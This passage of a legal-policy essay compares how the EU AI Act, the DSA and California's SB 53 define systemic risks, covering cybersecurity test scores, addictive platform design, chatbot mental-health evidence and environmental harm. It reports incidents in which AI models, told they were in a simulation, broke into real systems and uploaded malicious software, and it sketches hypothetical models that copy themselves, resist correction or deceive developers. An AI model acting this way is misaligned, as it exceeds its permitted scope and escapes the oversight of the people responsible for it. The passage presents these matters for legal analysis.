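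The provider's framework must also describe whether and how governments and other outsiders influence decisions to develop, release or use a model. This matters for national security because a security agency may know of a planned attack that the company doesn't know about. But if the agency also wants to use the model's hacking capabilities itself, it has a stake in its own advice on whether the model is safe to release.

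### Which interest loss of control threatens

Loss of control, the third named risk, does not clearly fall under any of the five interests. It could fall under safety because it resembles an accident. Nobody intends the harm, and the first victims might be people who depend on a machine or network that the model has disrupted. Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions loss of control near its references to major accidents and interference with critical infrastructure, which supports this reading but does not settle the question.

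The argument that these duties protect public security depends on the scale of the possible harm. If a model copied itself onto thousands of computers and hospitals or phone networks stopped working as a result, the effect on essential services would be the same as in a deliberate attack. A government would respond in much the same way, with the police, the military and its cybersecurity agency.

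But a model could escape control without injuring anyone or stopping any service. For example, a model that runs much of a country's scientific research could gradually steer it towards aims nobody chose, while resisting attempts to correct it. The laboratories would stay open, but people would lose the ability to decide together where research should go. That loss fits "society as a whole" better than the other two.

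Which interest loss of control threatens therefore depends on the scenario. The law doesn't require a provider to choose one interest, but the choice affects what the provider looks for. A provider that thinks only of safety will test whether the model can cause physical damage, and could miss a model that deceives its developers about their own research without causing any such damage.

### From a test score to a judgement about public security

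Providers send the Code's Model Reports to the AI Office, but some also publish a "system card" describing a new model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026 since overtaken by newer ones, is a useful example because readers can tell the evidence from the decision fairly easily.

One of the tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. OpenAI reported that the model solved 77.6% of them, compared with 67.4% for its predecessor. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" tier for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

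No percentage of solved puzzles matches that description. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High tier but couldn't rule it out, so it treated the model as High as a precaution. It then released the model with extra safeguards, including automated monitoring and a programme that gives vetted security professionals wider access.

The score alone can't decide the matter. If an attack on a grid operator takes ten steps, the model succeeds at each with a probability of 77.6%, and one failure ends the attempt, the model completes the attack about 8% of the time. If the defenders notice the first failed attempt and close the gap, the operator is fairly safe. If the attacker can try 30 times unnoticed, the chance of at least one success is about 92%. These assumptions are crude, since real steps differ in difficulty and aren't independent, but the danger clearly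 depends on the defenders as well as on the model.

A capture-the-flag score doesn't show who will have access to the model, which targets they could reach, or what would stop working, so an assessor has to consider these separately to judge the risk to public security. Under the Court's case law, help with breaking into energy or telecoms companies weighs far more than help with breaking into a company that runs gravel pits.

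A company's own measure of severity can also leave out harms to the interests that the law protects. OpenAI's framework concentrates on "severe" harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A three-day regional blackout could fall well short of both and still disrupt an essential service. A provider that assesses only harms above its own threshold may therefore assess less than EU law requires.

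### When security tests reached real systems

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The company judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

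Under the Court's definition, unauthorised access to a few organisations' systems is a crime or a security failure, but not by itself a threat to public security. It would be one if the systems supported an essential service. One of the incidents comes closer to such a threat than the others, because the model uploaded malicious software to a public repository, where other programmers could have downloaded it. Such harm can spread far beyond the original target, so its potential reach matters more than the initial number of victims.

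The incidents are harder to classify as loss of control. People set the tasks and the models carried them out, so the models were not pursuing aims of their own. But the people in charge were wrong about where the models were acting, and the models continued despite evidence of the mistake available to them. Calling the incidents only a configuration error would ignore the fact that the models continued. The incidents are better evidence of a risk to public security and safety than of harm already done to either.

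Under Measure 1.3 of the Code, a provider has to reassess its framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks from its models are not acceptable. The provider should then consider whether its safeguards would hold if a more capable model made the same mistake inside a grid operator's network, since limited damage in one incident doesn't show that they would.

### California's count of deaths and dollars

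California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, uses a much more concrete definition. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

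The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user. If a criminal directs every step of a cyberattack and the model only assists, the attack doesn't fit the second category, although the EU's Code would cover it.

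| Invented incident | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps to release a nerve agent; 60 people die | Catastrophic | Public security, safety, public health |
| A model attacks a phone network on its own; no injuries, $300 million in damage | Below the threshold | Public security |
| A model attacks a private factory on its own; no injuries, $2 billion in damage | Catastrophic | Safety; public security is doubtful |
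| A campaign uses a model to deceive three million voters; no injuries or damage | Not covered | Society as a whole, possibly fundamental rights |

The right-hand column shows only which interests are at stake, and each incident would still have to meet the rest of the EU definition. Even so, the phone network and the factory rank in opposite order under the two laws, because California's test is based on the loss, while the EU's concept of public security depends on what the damaged thing does for society.

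An advantage of SB 53's numerical thresholds is that a developer knows 51 deaths exceed the limit, and a court can check. The developer must still judge beforehand whether such an incident is foreseeable. But two assessors are at least arguing about the same event, whereas two assessors applying the term "public security" might not be.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out fundamental rights and civic discourse. Even a model's discrimination against a million job applicants would not qualify. California deals with discrimination in other laws, including rules on employers' use of automated decisions, so applicants still have some protection, but a developer can complete its catastrophic risk assessment without considering them.

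California's SB 53 requires more public disclosure than the EU's rules. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. The EU's Code requires a public summary only in some cases. An outsider may therefore learn more about how a company assessed the risk of a cyberattack on a European power grid from its California disclosures than from its EU ones.

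## Public health, minors and well-being

Article 34(1)(d) of the DSA requires platforms to assess negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental ...". This includes harm to health that builds up slowly, such as harm from false claims about vaccines or from a feed that keeps teenagers awake. California's SB 53, by contrast, counts deaths and injuries from a single incident.

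### A population, a group and a person

Public health is the health of a population, which can become more fragile before anyone falls ill. Health authorities aim to vaccinate 95% of children against measles because the virus does not spread easily at that level. If false claims reduce that share to 90% in one city, the number of unvaccinated children doubles and an outbreak becomes more likely, which puts everyone at greater risk, including babies too young for the vaccine. Each family's refusal adds only a little to the risk, and a platform that looked for sick users would not find any until the outbreak began.

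Minors are easier to harm than adults. The second report of the European Board for Digital Services covers content that is lawful and harmless for adults but harmful for children, such as some videos about fitness and ideal bodies. A platform can therefore fail to protect minors even if the health of its average user doesn't change.

The last part of Article 34(1)(d) protects individuals, but only against serious consequences. Months of lost sleep might qualify, but an evening lost to videos doesn't. On the most sensible reading, harm to one person can still be part of a systemic risk, because "serious" describes what happens to each victim, while "systemic" describes how the service causes the harm and how many people it could reach. For example, an online shop's countdown timers might drive only a few thousand customers into debt, but the shop shows them to every customer.

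Under Recital 83, these risks may also stem from coordinated disinformation about public health or from interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions. The recital doesn't place addiction under any one interest. The Board discusses addiction mainly under minors and well-being, but says it also undermines public health.

Age isn't the only source of vulnerability. The Commission often refers to "vulnerable adults", and a 2026 essay on the legal blog Verfassungsblog objects that this treats vulnerability as a fixed trait. The DSA's preamble instead refers to users "in vulnerable positions", which anyone can be in temporarily. A recently bereaved man, for instance, may find it much harder to leave a feed of sad videos than he would have a year earlier, and protections limited to accounts registered to teenagers wouldn't cover him.

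### Why children appear in both (b) and (d)

Category (b) covers the rights of the child, and (d) covers the protection of minors. The two largely overlap, and the Board deals with both in one chapter because platforms usually do the same. But Article 24 of the Charter gives children the right to express their views freely as well as the right to protection, and it requires decisions about them to treat their best interests as a primary consideration.

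The difference between (b) and (d) matters when a platform protects children by excluding them. Google's 2025 assessment lists "unnecessary or disproportionate limitations on minors' access to Search" among the risks it reviewed, alongside addiction and the use of children's data for advertising. If a search engine blocked every result about sexuality for users under 18, it would reduce their exposure to pornography, but a 15-year-old could no longer use it to find out how to get contraception. An assessor who considered only (d) might record the block as an improvement and miss the risk it creates under (b).

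Companies and civil society organisations told the Board that adults can use anonymous accounts to approach children unnoticed, but some organisations also defended anonymity as a safeguard for free expression.

Article 28 also requires every online platform that minors can access, except those run by the smallest companies, to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. A regulator can enforce this duty without showing that a risk is systemic.

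### Gender-based violence as a separate entry

The DSA lists gender-based violence alongside health and well-being, although it is a type of conduct and they are goods that conduct can damage. The DSA doesn't define it or explain why it is on the list. One good reason to name it is that a platform could otherwise treat threats as illegal content, a published address as a privacy problem and a politician's withdrawal from debate as a loss of expression, and each might look modest on its own. The Board's report connects these effects, which include psychological distress, financial damage, danger to physical safety and silence.

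The separate entry also covers abuse that isn't yet a crime everywhere in the EU. A 2024 directive requires member states to criminalise cyberstalking, some forms of online harassment and the sharing of intimate images without consent, but they have until June 2027 to do so.

Domestic abuse is particularly hard to detect from within a single service. Women's Aid's *Submission to the European Commission* (2026) describes online domestic abuse as an important part of the Irish charity's daily work. The German counselling federation bff told the Board that platforms often analyse only the abuse on their own services, although abusers use technology to extend control they already have offline. For example, if a man comments "nice coat" under his former wife's photo an hour after she has left a café, she learns that he was watching her, but a moderator would see a compliment and a filter for hateful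 words would not flag it.

### What the Board found on health, harmful content and chatbots

Fact-checkers told the Board that cancer treatments, vaccines and "wellness" trends are the most common subjects of health misinformation. Civil society organisations saw viral posts in several languages about unproven and sometimes dangerous cures. Some blamed payments to creators, because health falsehoods are easy to generate automatically and don't depend on the news. A false cancer cure, for example, can earn money for years.

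Marketplaces can damage public health more directly. The Board mentions counterfeit blood pressure monitors and skin-lightening creams that contain mercury. LinkedIn includes advertisements for legal but harmful substances, so even a professional network has a public health risk to assess.

Harmful content on social media includes posts that promote self-harm, eating disorders or dangerous "challenges". Other material, such as a video about dieting, may be innocuous on its own but becomes harmful when a user sees fifty like it. The Board adds that engagement-based recommender systems may lead to addiction-like behaviour even if none of the content is harmful.

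The report discusses chatbots mainly as features inside platforms. The Board notes concerns about their effects on minors' mental well-being, and Save the Children Denmark warns that children now encounter AI tools by default. The report does not estimate how often chatbots cause harm.

### How TikTok measures the risk from its feed

TikTok's 2025 assessment uses the term "Concentrated Content" for material that may be fine to view occasionally but problematic to view repeatedly. According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), the company rates this risk only as part of "Online Engagement Risks", a category that also includes dangerous challenges and social comparison, and gives one set of ratings for minors and adults together. It rates severity as "Medium-High", probability as "Likely", and overall risk as "Medium-High" before mitigation and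 "Medium" after it.

A reader can't tell from this whether the feed is more dangerous for a 14-year-old than for a 40-year-old. TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models that avoid recommending a series of similar videos, but the report doesn't disclose how many similar videos they allow. As Isola points out, TikTok supports its lower residual rating partly with the number of rule-breaking videos it removed, but dispersion applies to videos that break no rules. If TikTok deleted twice as many self-harm videos next year, a user could still receive just as many permitted videos about despair.

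The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) compares Meta's and TikTok's EU reports with internal documents from US lawsuits. The documents show that both companies track compulsive use, late-night use and unwanted contact from adults in detail, but their EU reports include very little of this data.

The documents also contain results for the safeguards that the companies present to regulators. New screen-time tools reduced use by no more than 5%, or up to six minutes a day for someone who spends two hours on an app. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't use an optional reminder to take a break. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that 1.5% of TikTok users enabled screen-time breaks between January 2024 and January 2025. The documents come from litigation, where each side selects evidence that helps its case, but the companies could correct any misleading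 impression by publishing the full figures.

### The addictive-design cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission has opened several cases over these weaknesses. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's provisional view, and the company can then inspect the file and reply before any decision.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Subject of the preliminary finding |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design |
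| 29 April | Meta | Keeping children under 13 off Instagram and Facebook |
| 10 July | Meta | Addictive design |
| July | TikTok | Adults' ability to view minors' accounts |
| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the recommender system |

The addictive-design cases concern the same four features. Infinite scroll removes the natural end of a page, autoplay starts the next video without the user choosing it, push notifications bring people back, and a highly personalised recommender system makes the next item hard to resist. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) describes how constant new content can put users into "autopilot mode". The Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it.

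In July, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) made similar criticisms of Meta. Meta's time-management tools are easy to dismiss, even those it turns on by default for teenagers. Its parental controls work only if parents have the time and technical skill to use them. In both cases, the Commission relied on risk assessments, internal data, replies to its requests for information, published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction.

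It wants both companies to change the design itself. Meta should switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender system less dependent on engagement. TikTok should disable infinite scroll over time and introduce breaks that also work at night. Defaults matter a great deal here because if only 1.5% of users switch on a break, the other 98.5% never see one. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes the related argument that parental controls shift responsibility from platforms to families.

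The November finding concerns both what the feed shows and how long people watch it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the system recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system. The officials also said TikTok had identified some of these problems itself but had not analysed them properly.

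TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them, according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). None of the findings in the table had led to a final decision by early November. In July the Commission was still investigating whether Instagram and Facebook also create rabbit holes. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (Isola, 2026) reports that the Commission has also opened a case against the online shop Shein, partly over points that reward users for activity.

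An earlier case concerned an app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in 2024. The app rewarded users with points for watching videos, and TikTok had not assessed the risks before launching it. The Commission opened proceedings that April, and by August it had accepted TikTok's binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU. TikTok gave up far less by removing a rewards scheme from a new app than it would by rebuilding its main feed.

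Some lawyers doubt that the Commission can go so far. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta findings contestable and reads the findings as largely strategic and symbolic. An obvious difficulty is that the DSA mentions behavioural addictions only in its preamble, which can't create a duty. The Commission's best answer is that Article 34 names well-being and the design of the service, while Article 35 lists changes to design and interface among the possible mitigation measures. These provisions support a duty to address compulsive use, but it is less clear that the DSA allows the Commission to insist on one solution if a company can show that another works equally well.

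The Commission's criticism of the risk assessments is easier to defend. If a company has data on children's use at two in the morning and leaves it out, its assessment is incomplete, whatever scientists conclude about depression. One EU official told RTÉ that the Commission had found "really serious shortcomings" in several of TikTok's reports.

### The dispute over adolescent mental health

Researchers disagree about whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and by how much. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in the United States and the United Kingdom. Because such data can be analysed in thousands of defensible ways, they ran a very large number of analyses instead of choosing one. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being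 (a correlation of about 0.06). The association was negative, but only slightly more so than the association between regularly eating potatoes and well-being.

Twenge, Haidt, Lozano and colleagues (2022), in *Specification curve analysis shows that social media use is linked to poor mental health*, objected that this result combined social media with television and other screens, and girls with boys. They applied the same method to the same surveys but focused on social media, and found typical associations of 0.11 to 0.24, particularly among girls. The top of that range is about four times the earlier figure. The direction of cause is still unclear, because unhappy teenagers may spend more time online.

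Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, came closer to measuring a causal effect. Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, so they could compare students at colleges that had it with students at colleges that didn't yet. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. They put this at about 22% of the effect of losing a job on mental health.

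That shift would move a student in the middle of the group only to about the 53rd percentile of poor mental health. But small average effects can matter for a population. Suppose 10% of students have symptoms above a clinical threshold, scores follow a bell curve, and everyone's score worsens by 0.085 standard deviations. The share above the threshold rises to about 11.6%, or 16,000 more people in every million. A public health authority would want to know about that increase, even if a doctor might not notice the change in any one patient.

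The two camps disagree mainly about causation, which teenagers are affected most, and how large an effect must be to justify intervention. They disagree less about the numbers than their public arguments suggest, since even the more worrying averages are modest.

None of these studies tests the features the Commission wants to change. The Facebook of 2004 to 2006 had no infinite scroll or personalised video feed, and its users were college students, not 13-year-olds. The Facebook study supports concern about social comparison more than about autoplay.

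In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) offer more direct evidence on compulsive use. They paid some American adults to reduce their phone use temporarily and let others set limits on their own future use. They estimated from the participants' behaviour that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. The limits also reduced use substantially, so a well-designed tool can work if people adopt it. Regularly spending time in ways one would rather not is plausibly a loss of well-being in itself, though this evidence doesn't prove damage to mental health. Whether the loss is "serious" enough for Article 34(1)(d) depends on how much time is involved and what it displaces, so the missing figures on night use matter.

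### What the evidence on chatbots can and cannot show

The AI Act names public health as a protected interest but doesn't mention mental well-being. The Code of Practice includes public mental health only among the examples a provider must consider, so emotional dependence on a chatbot has to meet the same test as discrimination to count as a systemic risk.

The most widely quoted figures come from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people.

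These figures show that very many people in distress talk to a chatbot. They don't show that the chatbot caused the distress, because many people think about suicide without ever using one. Nor do they show whether users felt better or worse afterwards. Rare events are also hard to count, and OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are difficult to detect and measure. If 1,500 people in a million are at risk, and an automated detector flags all of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, about 40% of its flags are false.

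In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text or with one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation with it, for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with others. The experiment can test the effects of the type of chatbot and conversation, but it did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to the chatbot longer. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether chatbots make people lonelier overall.

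Chatbots can also help. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) tested a purpose-built therapy chatbot with 210 adults. Participants with depression improved considerably more than those on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations, so the result doesn't extend to general chatbots used without supervision. Still, it is a reason not to make every chatbot refuse to discuss despair in order to reduce the risk.

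Emotional dependence is hard to classify as a systemic risk under the Code, because such a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and people can become attached to quite simple software. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a companion, and the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. Their attachment seems to have depended more on the older model's warm manner than on its abilities, and a provider could cite this as evidence that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. The AI Office could reply that better memory and more natural speech make dependence deeper and more common. A provider could test that claim by giving old and new models the same tone and comparing how dependent users become over several months.

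### An engineered pathogen, a vaccine rumour and a user in crisis

The AI Act covers the risk that an advanced model helps someone turn a mild virus into a deadly one, because an epidemic would damage public health across the EU and the Code names biological weapons among the risks every signatory must assess. The provider has to act before releasing the model, because no later measure could recall the virus.

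The DSA plays a smaller part because a private exchange with a model isn't content on a platform. But a marketplace would have to assess whether criminals could buy restricted materials from its sellers, and a video site would have to assess whether users might spread the instructions. After an outbreak, platforms would also have to deal with false cures, and the threat to public health could trigger the crisis powers in Article 36.

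The roles of the two laws are nearly reversed for a vaccine rumour. Suppose parents sincerely share a false story that a vaccine causes infertility, and 20 million people see it. The story is probably lawful, but the DSA covers its effect on public health, and the platform must examine whether its feed or its payments to creators helped the story spread. The duty doesn't require the platform to remove the story. The platform could stop paying for videos that repeat it or show information from health authorities beside them. Recital 83 mentions coordinated campaigns, but Article 34 also covers false claims that people share sincerely.

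The AI Act doesn't apply to the parents' posts, because no AI model was involved. If a campaign used an advanced model to hold persuasive conversations with millions of parents, the model's provider would have to treat that as harmful manipulation. If a chatbot only repeated the rumour when someone asked about vaccines, that wouldn't be strategic manipulation. The provider would still have to consider the risk to public health, but could argue that older models make more such errors.

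The hardest case is a chatbot that deepens one user's crisis. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to seek help. The company had acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

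Such a death is a serious consequence for a person's well-being under Article 34(1)(d), but the DSA's duty applies only if the chatbot belongs to a designated service. A chatbot inside a very large social network qualifies. A stand-alone chatbot isn't an online platform because it doesn't spread users' posts to the public. ChatGPT has been designated as a search engine, but it is uncertain how far that designation covers a conversation that involves no search. Where the duty applies, the company has to assess the pattern behind the harm, such as safeguards that weaken after several hours, and not just the one conversation.

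Under the AI Act, a model weakness that contributes to a user's crisis could affect public health if the model has hundreds of millions of users, though a single person's crisis isn't a public health matter in the ordinary sense. The provider could also treat the weakness as a risk to the right to mental integrity in Article 3 of the Charter. In either case, the risk must still pass the filter for systemic risks. The duty to report serious incidents has a lower threshold, since a signatory must report a death in which its model was involved even if it never classed emotional harm as a systemic risk.

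Other rules protect individuals whether or not the risk is systemic. Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability in ways that distort people's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on product liability also cover software and medically recognised psychological damage. A family could then claim compensation over a defective chatbot, but would still have to prove that the defect caused the harm.

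## Society as a whole: environment, economy and concentrated power

The AI Act's list of protected interests ends with "the society as a whole", which the Act doesn't explain. Whether a model's provider has to consider climate damage or mass unemployment depends largely on what the phrase covers beyond the other listed interests, which are public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights.

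### Three readings of the phrase

The narrowest reading of "society as a whole" treats it as a summary of the other four interests, so a provider could stop after checking those four. Palumbo points out that the General Court used the same words in the *Amazon* case to describe systemic risks under the DSA in general. But judges usually prefer an interpretation that gives every part of a law some effect, and the word "or" before the phrase suggests an alternative, not a summary. Recital 110 also mentions economic security, which doesn't fit easily under any of the other four.

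The phrase could instead be a residual category for collective harms, which damage something people share without necessarily wronging any one person. The words "as a whole" support this reading, as does the recital's example of a chain reaction that affects an entire city, field of activity or community. An assessor could apply this reading by asking which shared institution or resource would stop functioning. However, the Act does not limit the phrase to collective harms.

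The widest reading of "society as a whole" covers any large social effect. It is supported by the European Commission's text of Recital 110, which introduces its examples with "include, but are not limited to", and by the fact that legislators in 2024 could hardly foresee everything models would do. But if every large social effect counts, the four specific interests are almost unnecessary, and a company that risks a large fine can't tell in advance what it has to assess.

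The readings lead to different results for these invented effects of an advanced model:

| Effect | Summary of the other four | Collective harms | Any large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of funds use the model, sell the same shares at once and force stock exchanges to close for a week | Doubtful | Covered | Covered |
| Most ministries come to depend on one provider, which can dictate its terms | Doubtful | Covered | Covered |
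| Far fewer people learn foreign languages because the model translates for them | Not covered | Doubtful | Covered |

The collective reading fits the text best because it gives "society as a whole" its own meaning without making the other four interests redundant. Some cases remain hard under this reading, such as the decline in language learning, which some people would regard as a cultural loss and others as time saved.

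### Whether the lists are open or closed

Article 34(1) of the DSA requires assessments to "include" four categories of risk, which suggests that the list is open. Palumbo took this view in an article accepted shortly before the *Amazon* judgment, but later found hints in the judgment that the list is exhaustive. The judges described the listed risks as those that very large platforms may cause, and never mentioned any others.

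Stanescu replies that the Court didn't decide the question and may have mentioned only the listed risks because they were the relevant ones. This reading is more convincing because Amazon had argued that marketplaces pose no systemic risks, and the judges could reject that argument by finding that marketplaces pose some of the listed risks.

The AI Act's list, by contrast, names five interests without "include" or "such as", so it reads as complete, but its last item is vague enough to cover almost anything. Palumbo therefore considers the definition essentially open-ended and the category "potentially as large and methodologically difficult to constrain as it can be".

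Palumbo suggests two conditions for protecting an interest that neither law lists: the EU treaties or the Charter must recognise it, and it must relate to a social system. The first condition excludes little, since the treaties mention even tourism and sport. Which interests qualify therefore depends mostly on the second, which again raises the problem that there is no agreed theory of how social systems fail.

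### Thirteen categories from 86 documents

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) uses the AI Act's definition to examine how far systemic risk extends. The team searched three academic databases for work on AI that used terms such as "systemic risk", "societal harm" or "existential risk", and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, which left 112 to check thoroughly, and 86 remained after that check.

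From these, they derived 13 categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. They also identified 50 sources of risk, such as biased training data, dependence on a few providers and races between developers.

The number of categories, 13, depends on how one divides the subject. Discrimination, for instance, also concerns fundamental rights, and irreversibility could apply to any of the other risks. Public health, the first interest in the Act's definition, has no category of its own. Uuk and colleagues based this version on a rapid review, included many documents that hadn't been peer reviewed, and deliberately didn't judge whether the risks were plausible. Their taxonomy is good evidence of what academics worry about, but it can't show how likely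 those harms are or whether the law covers them.

Samwald and colleagues also name four of these subjects among the Code of Practice's examples of candidate risks: the environment, non-human welfare, economic security and concentration of power. Each must still meet the Code's criteria to count as a systemic risk.

### The environment

The environment has the firmest basis in EU law of the four. Article 37 of the Charter requires EU policies to integrate a high level of environmental protection. Trogrlic, in a 2025 master's thesis on platform regulation, explains that this is a principle, not an individual right. But Article 1 of the AI Act mentions environmental protection in the same phrase as the Charter's fundamental rights, so a provider might have to consider the environment even if "society as a whole" had no meaning of its own.

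The harder requirement to meet is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues argue that it is, because the most advanced models need disproportionate amounts of electricity and water, especially when they "reason" at length before answering. On this argument, however, the harm depends more on a model's size and use than on its capabilities. A badly designed model could use as much electricity as a leading one and be far less capable.

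Some providers measure their environmental footprint. In July 2025 Mistral AI published a life-cycle analysis of its model Mistral Large 2, estimating that training and 18 months of use emitted 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. That is about 13,600 tonnes a year, or less than five millionths of the EU's annual emissions of roughly 3 billion tonnes. Larger models with more users emit more, but an assessor who looks at one model at a time may never find a significant impact on the EU market. A life-cycle analysis is also not a systemic-risk assessment, in which the assessor would have to decide whether the damage is acceptable.

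The DSA doesn't mention climate or sustainability, as *Climate breakdown as systemic risk in DSA* (2023) notes. Kaesling and Wolf, in *Sustainability and Risk Management under the Digital Services Act* (2025), use sustainability to test when an unlisted risk counts as systemic. Hacker and colleagues cite Kaesling and Wolf among the scholars who believe environmental harm threatens the interests the DSA protects, and they agree with this view.

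The environment can be an additional interest if the list is open. Even if the list is closed, environmental damage can still count through its effects on listed interests, such as deaths in heatwaves as harm to public health. Another link is the right to private and family life, which the European Court of Human Rights held in *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024) can be violated by inadequate climate policy. Trogrlic notes that Article 7 of the Charter corresponds to that right. The DSA lists Article 7 by name. But the judgment concerned a state's climate policy, and applying it to one company's servers would extend it considerably.

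In *Why is enforcement of the DSA systemic risk framework still ignoring environmental risks?* (2026), Griffin counts as environmental risks both direct damage from data centres and indirect damage from targeted advertising, disposable goods and climate disinformation. Martin Husovec objects that the DSA aims at a safe "online environment" and that such damage is too weakly linked to it. Griffin replies that Article 34 expressly covers public health and elections, which are also offline matters.

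That answer fits disinformation and advertising well, because what users see affects what they believe and buy. It fits data centres less well, because their emissions depend on how much video they process, not on what the videos show. Article 34 does cover risks from the "functioning" of a service and its related systems, which favours Griffin if read literally.

In practice, platforms have hardly assessed environmental risks. Griffin finds only passing references in their reports, for instance to climate misinformation, and nothing on the environmental impact of their own operations. The Board's two annual reports don't mention that impact either. Griffin counted 14 enforcement proceedings and 63 requests for information by the Commission, none of which dealt with it.

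### Non-human welfare

Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union recognises animals as sentient beings and requires the EU and its member states to pay full regard to their welfare in certain policies, including the internal market and technological development. The AI Act is an internal market law, so animal welfare is relevant to how the EU applies it. But Article 13 isn't addressed to companies, and Recital 110 of the AI Act doesn't mention animals.

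A provider might ask whether its model could help a farming company keep more animals in worse conditions. Farmers kept animals this way long before AI, so the provider would have to show whether advanced capabilities make the harm substantially worse. The DSA covers animals mainly through its category of illegal content, which would include unlawful videos of cruelty.

"Non-human" could also include AI systems. Uuk and colleagues put animals and AI capable of suffering in the same category, but Article 13 covers only animals, and no EU law recognises the welfare of software. In May 2025, Anthropic voluntarily included a welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4 in the model's documentation. The assessment examined whether the model might have interests of its own and didn't address what the model could do to animals.

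### Economic security

Economic security is narrower than prosperity. The Commission's 2023 economic security strategy named risks to supply chains, critical infrastructure and sensitive technology, along with the use of economic dependence as a weapon. A recession would reduce prosperity but need not make the EU less secure. Economic security would be threatened, even if the economy were growing, if a foreign government could cut European hospitals off from an AI model they rely on.

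This is the only one of the four examples that Recital 110 names. It also passes the filter fairly easily when hospitals or power companies use a model that no weaker one could replace. A provider could start by counting the essential services that depend on its model and estimating how long they would take to switch to another.

The DSA doesn't name economic security, but public security covers some threats to it, such as a false rumour of a bank failure that leads people to empty a region's cash machines. A marketplace's effect on Europe's dependence on foreign factories is much harder to fit under Article 34.

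There is little evidence that companies assess risks to economic security. METR (2025) published a sample framework in which a hypothetical developer reviews risks to economic security and non-human welfare. A company could easily mention both in this way, but the sample doesn't show what a serious assessment of either would contain.

### Concentrated power

Uuk and colleagues define the risk of concentrated power as military, economic or political power accumulating with whoever possesses or controls AI. EU law only partly addresses it. Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union commits the EU to democracy and the rule of law, which unchecked private or state power can undermine. Competition law forbids companies from abusing a dominant position but allows them to hold one, so it doesn't prevent a provider from becoming dominant by making the best model.

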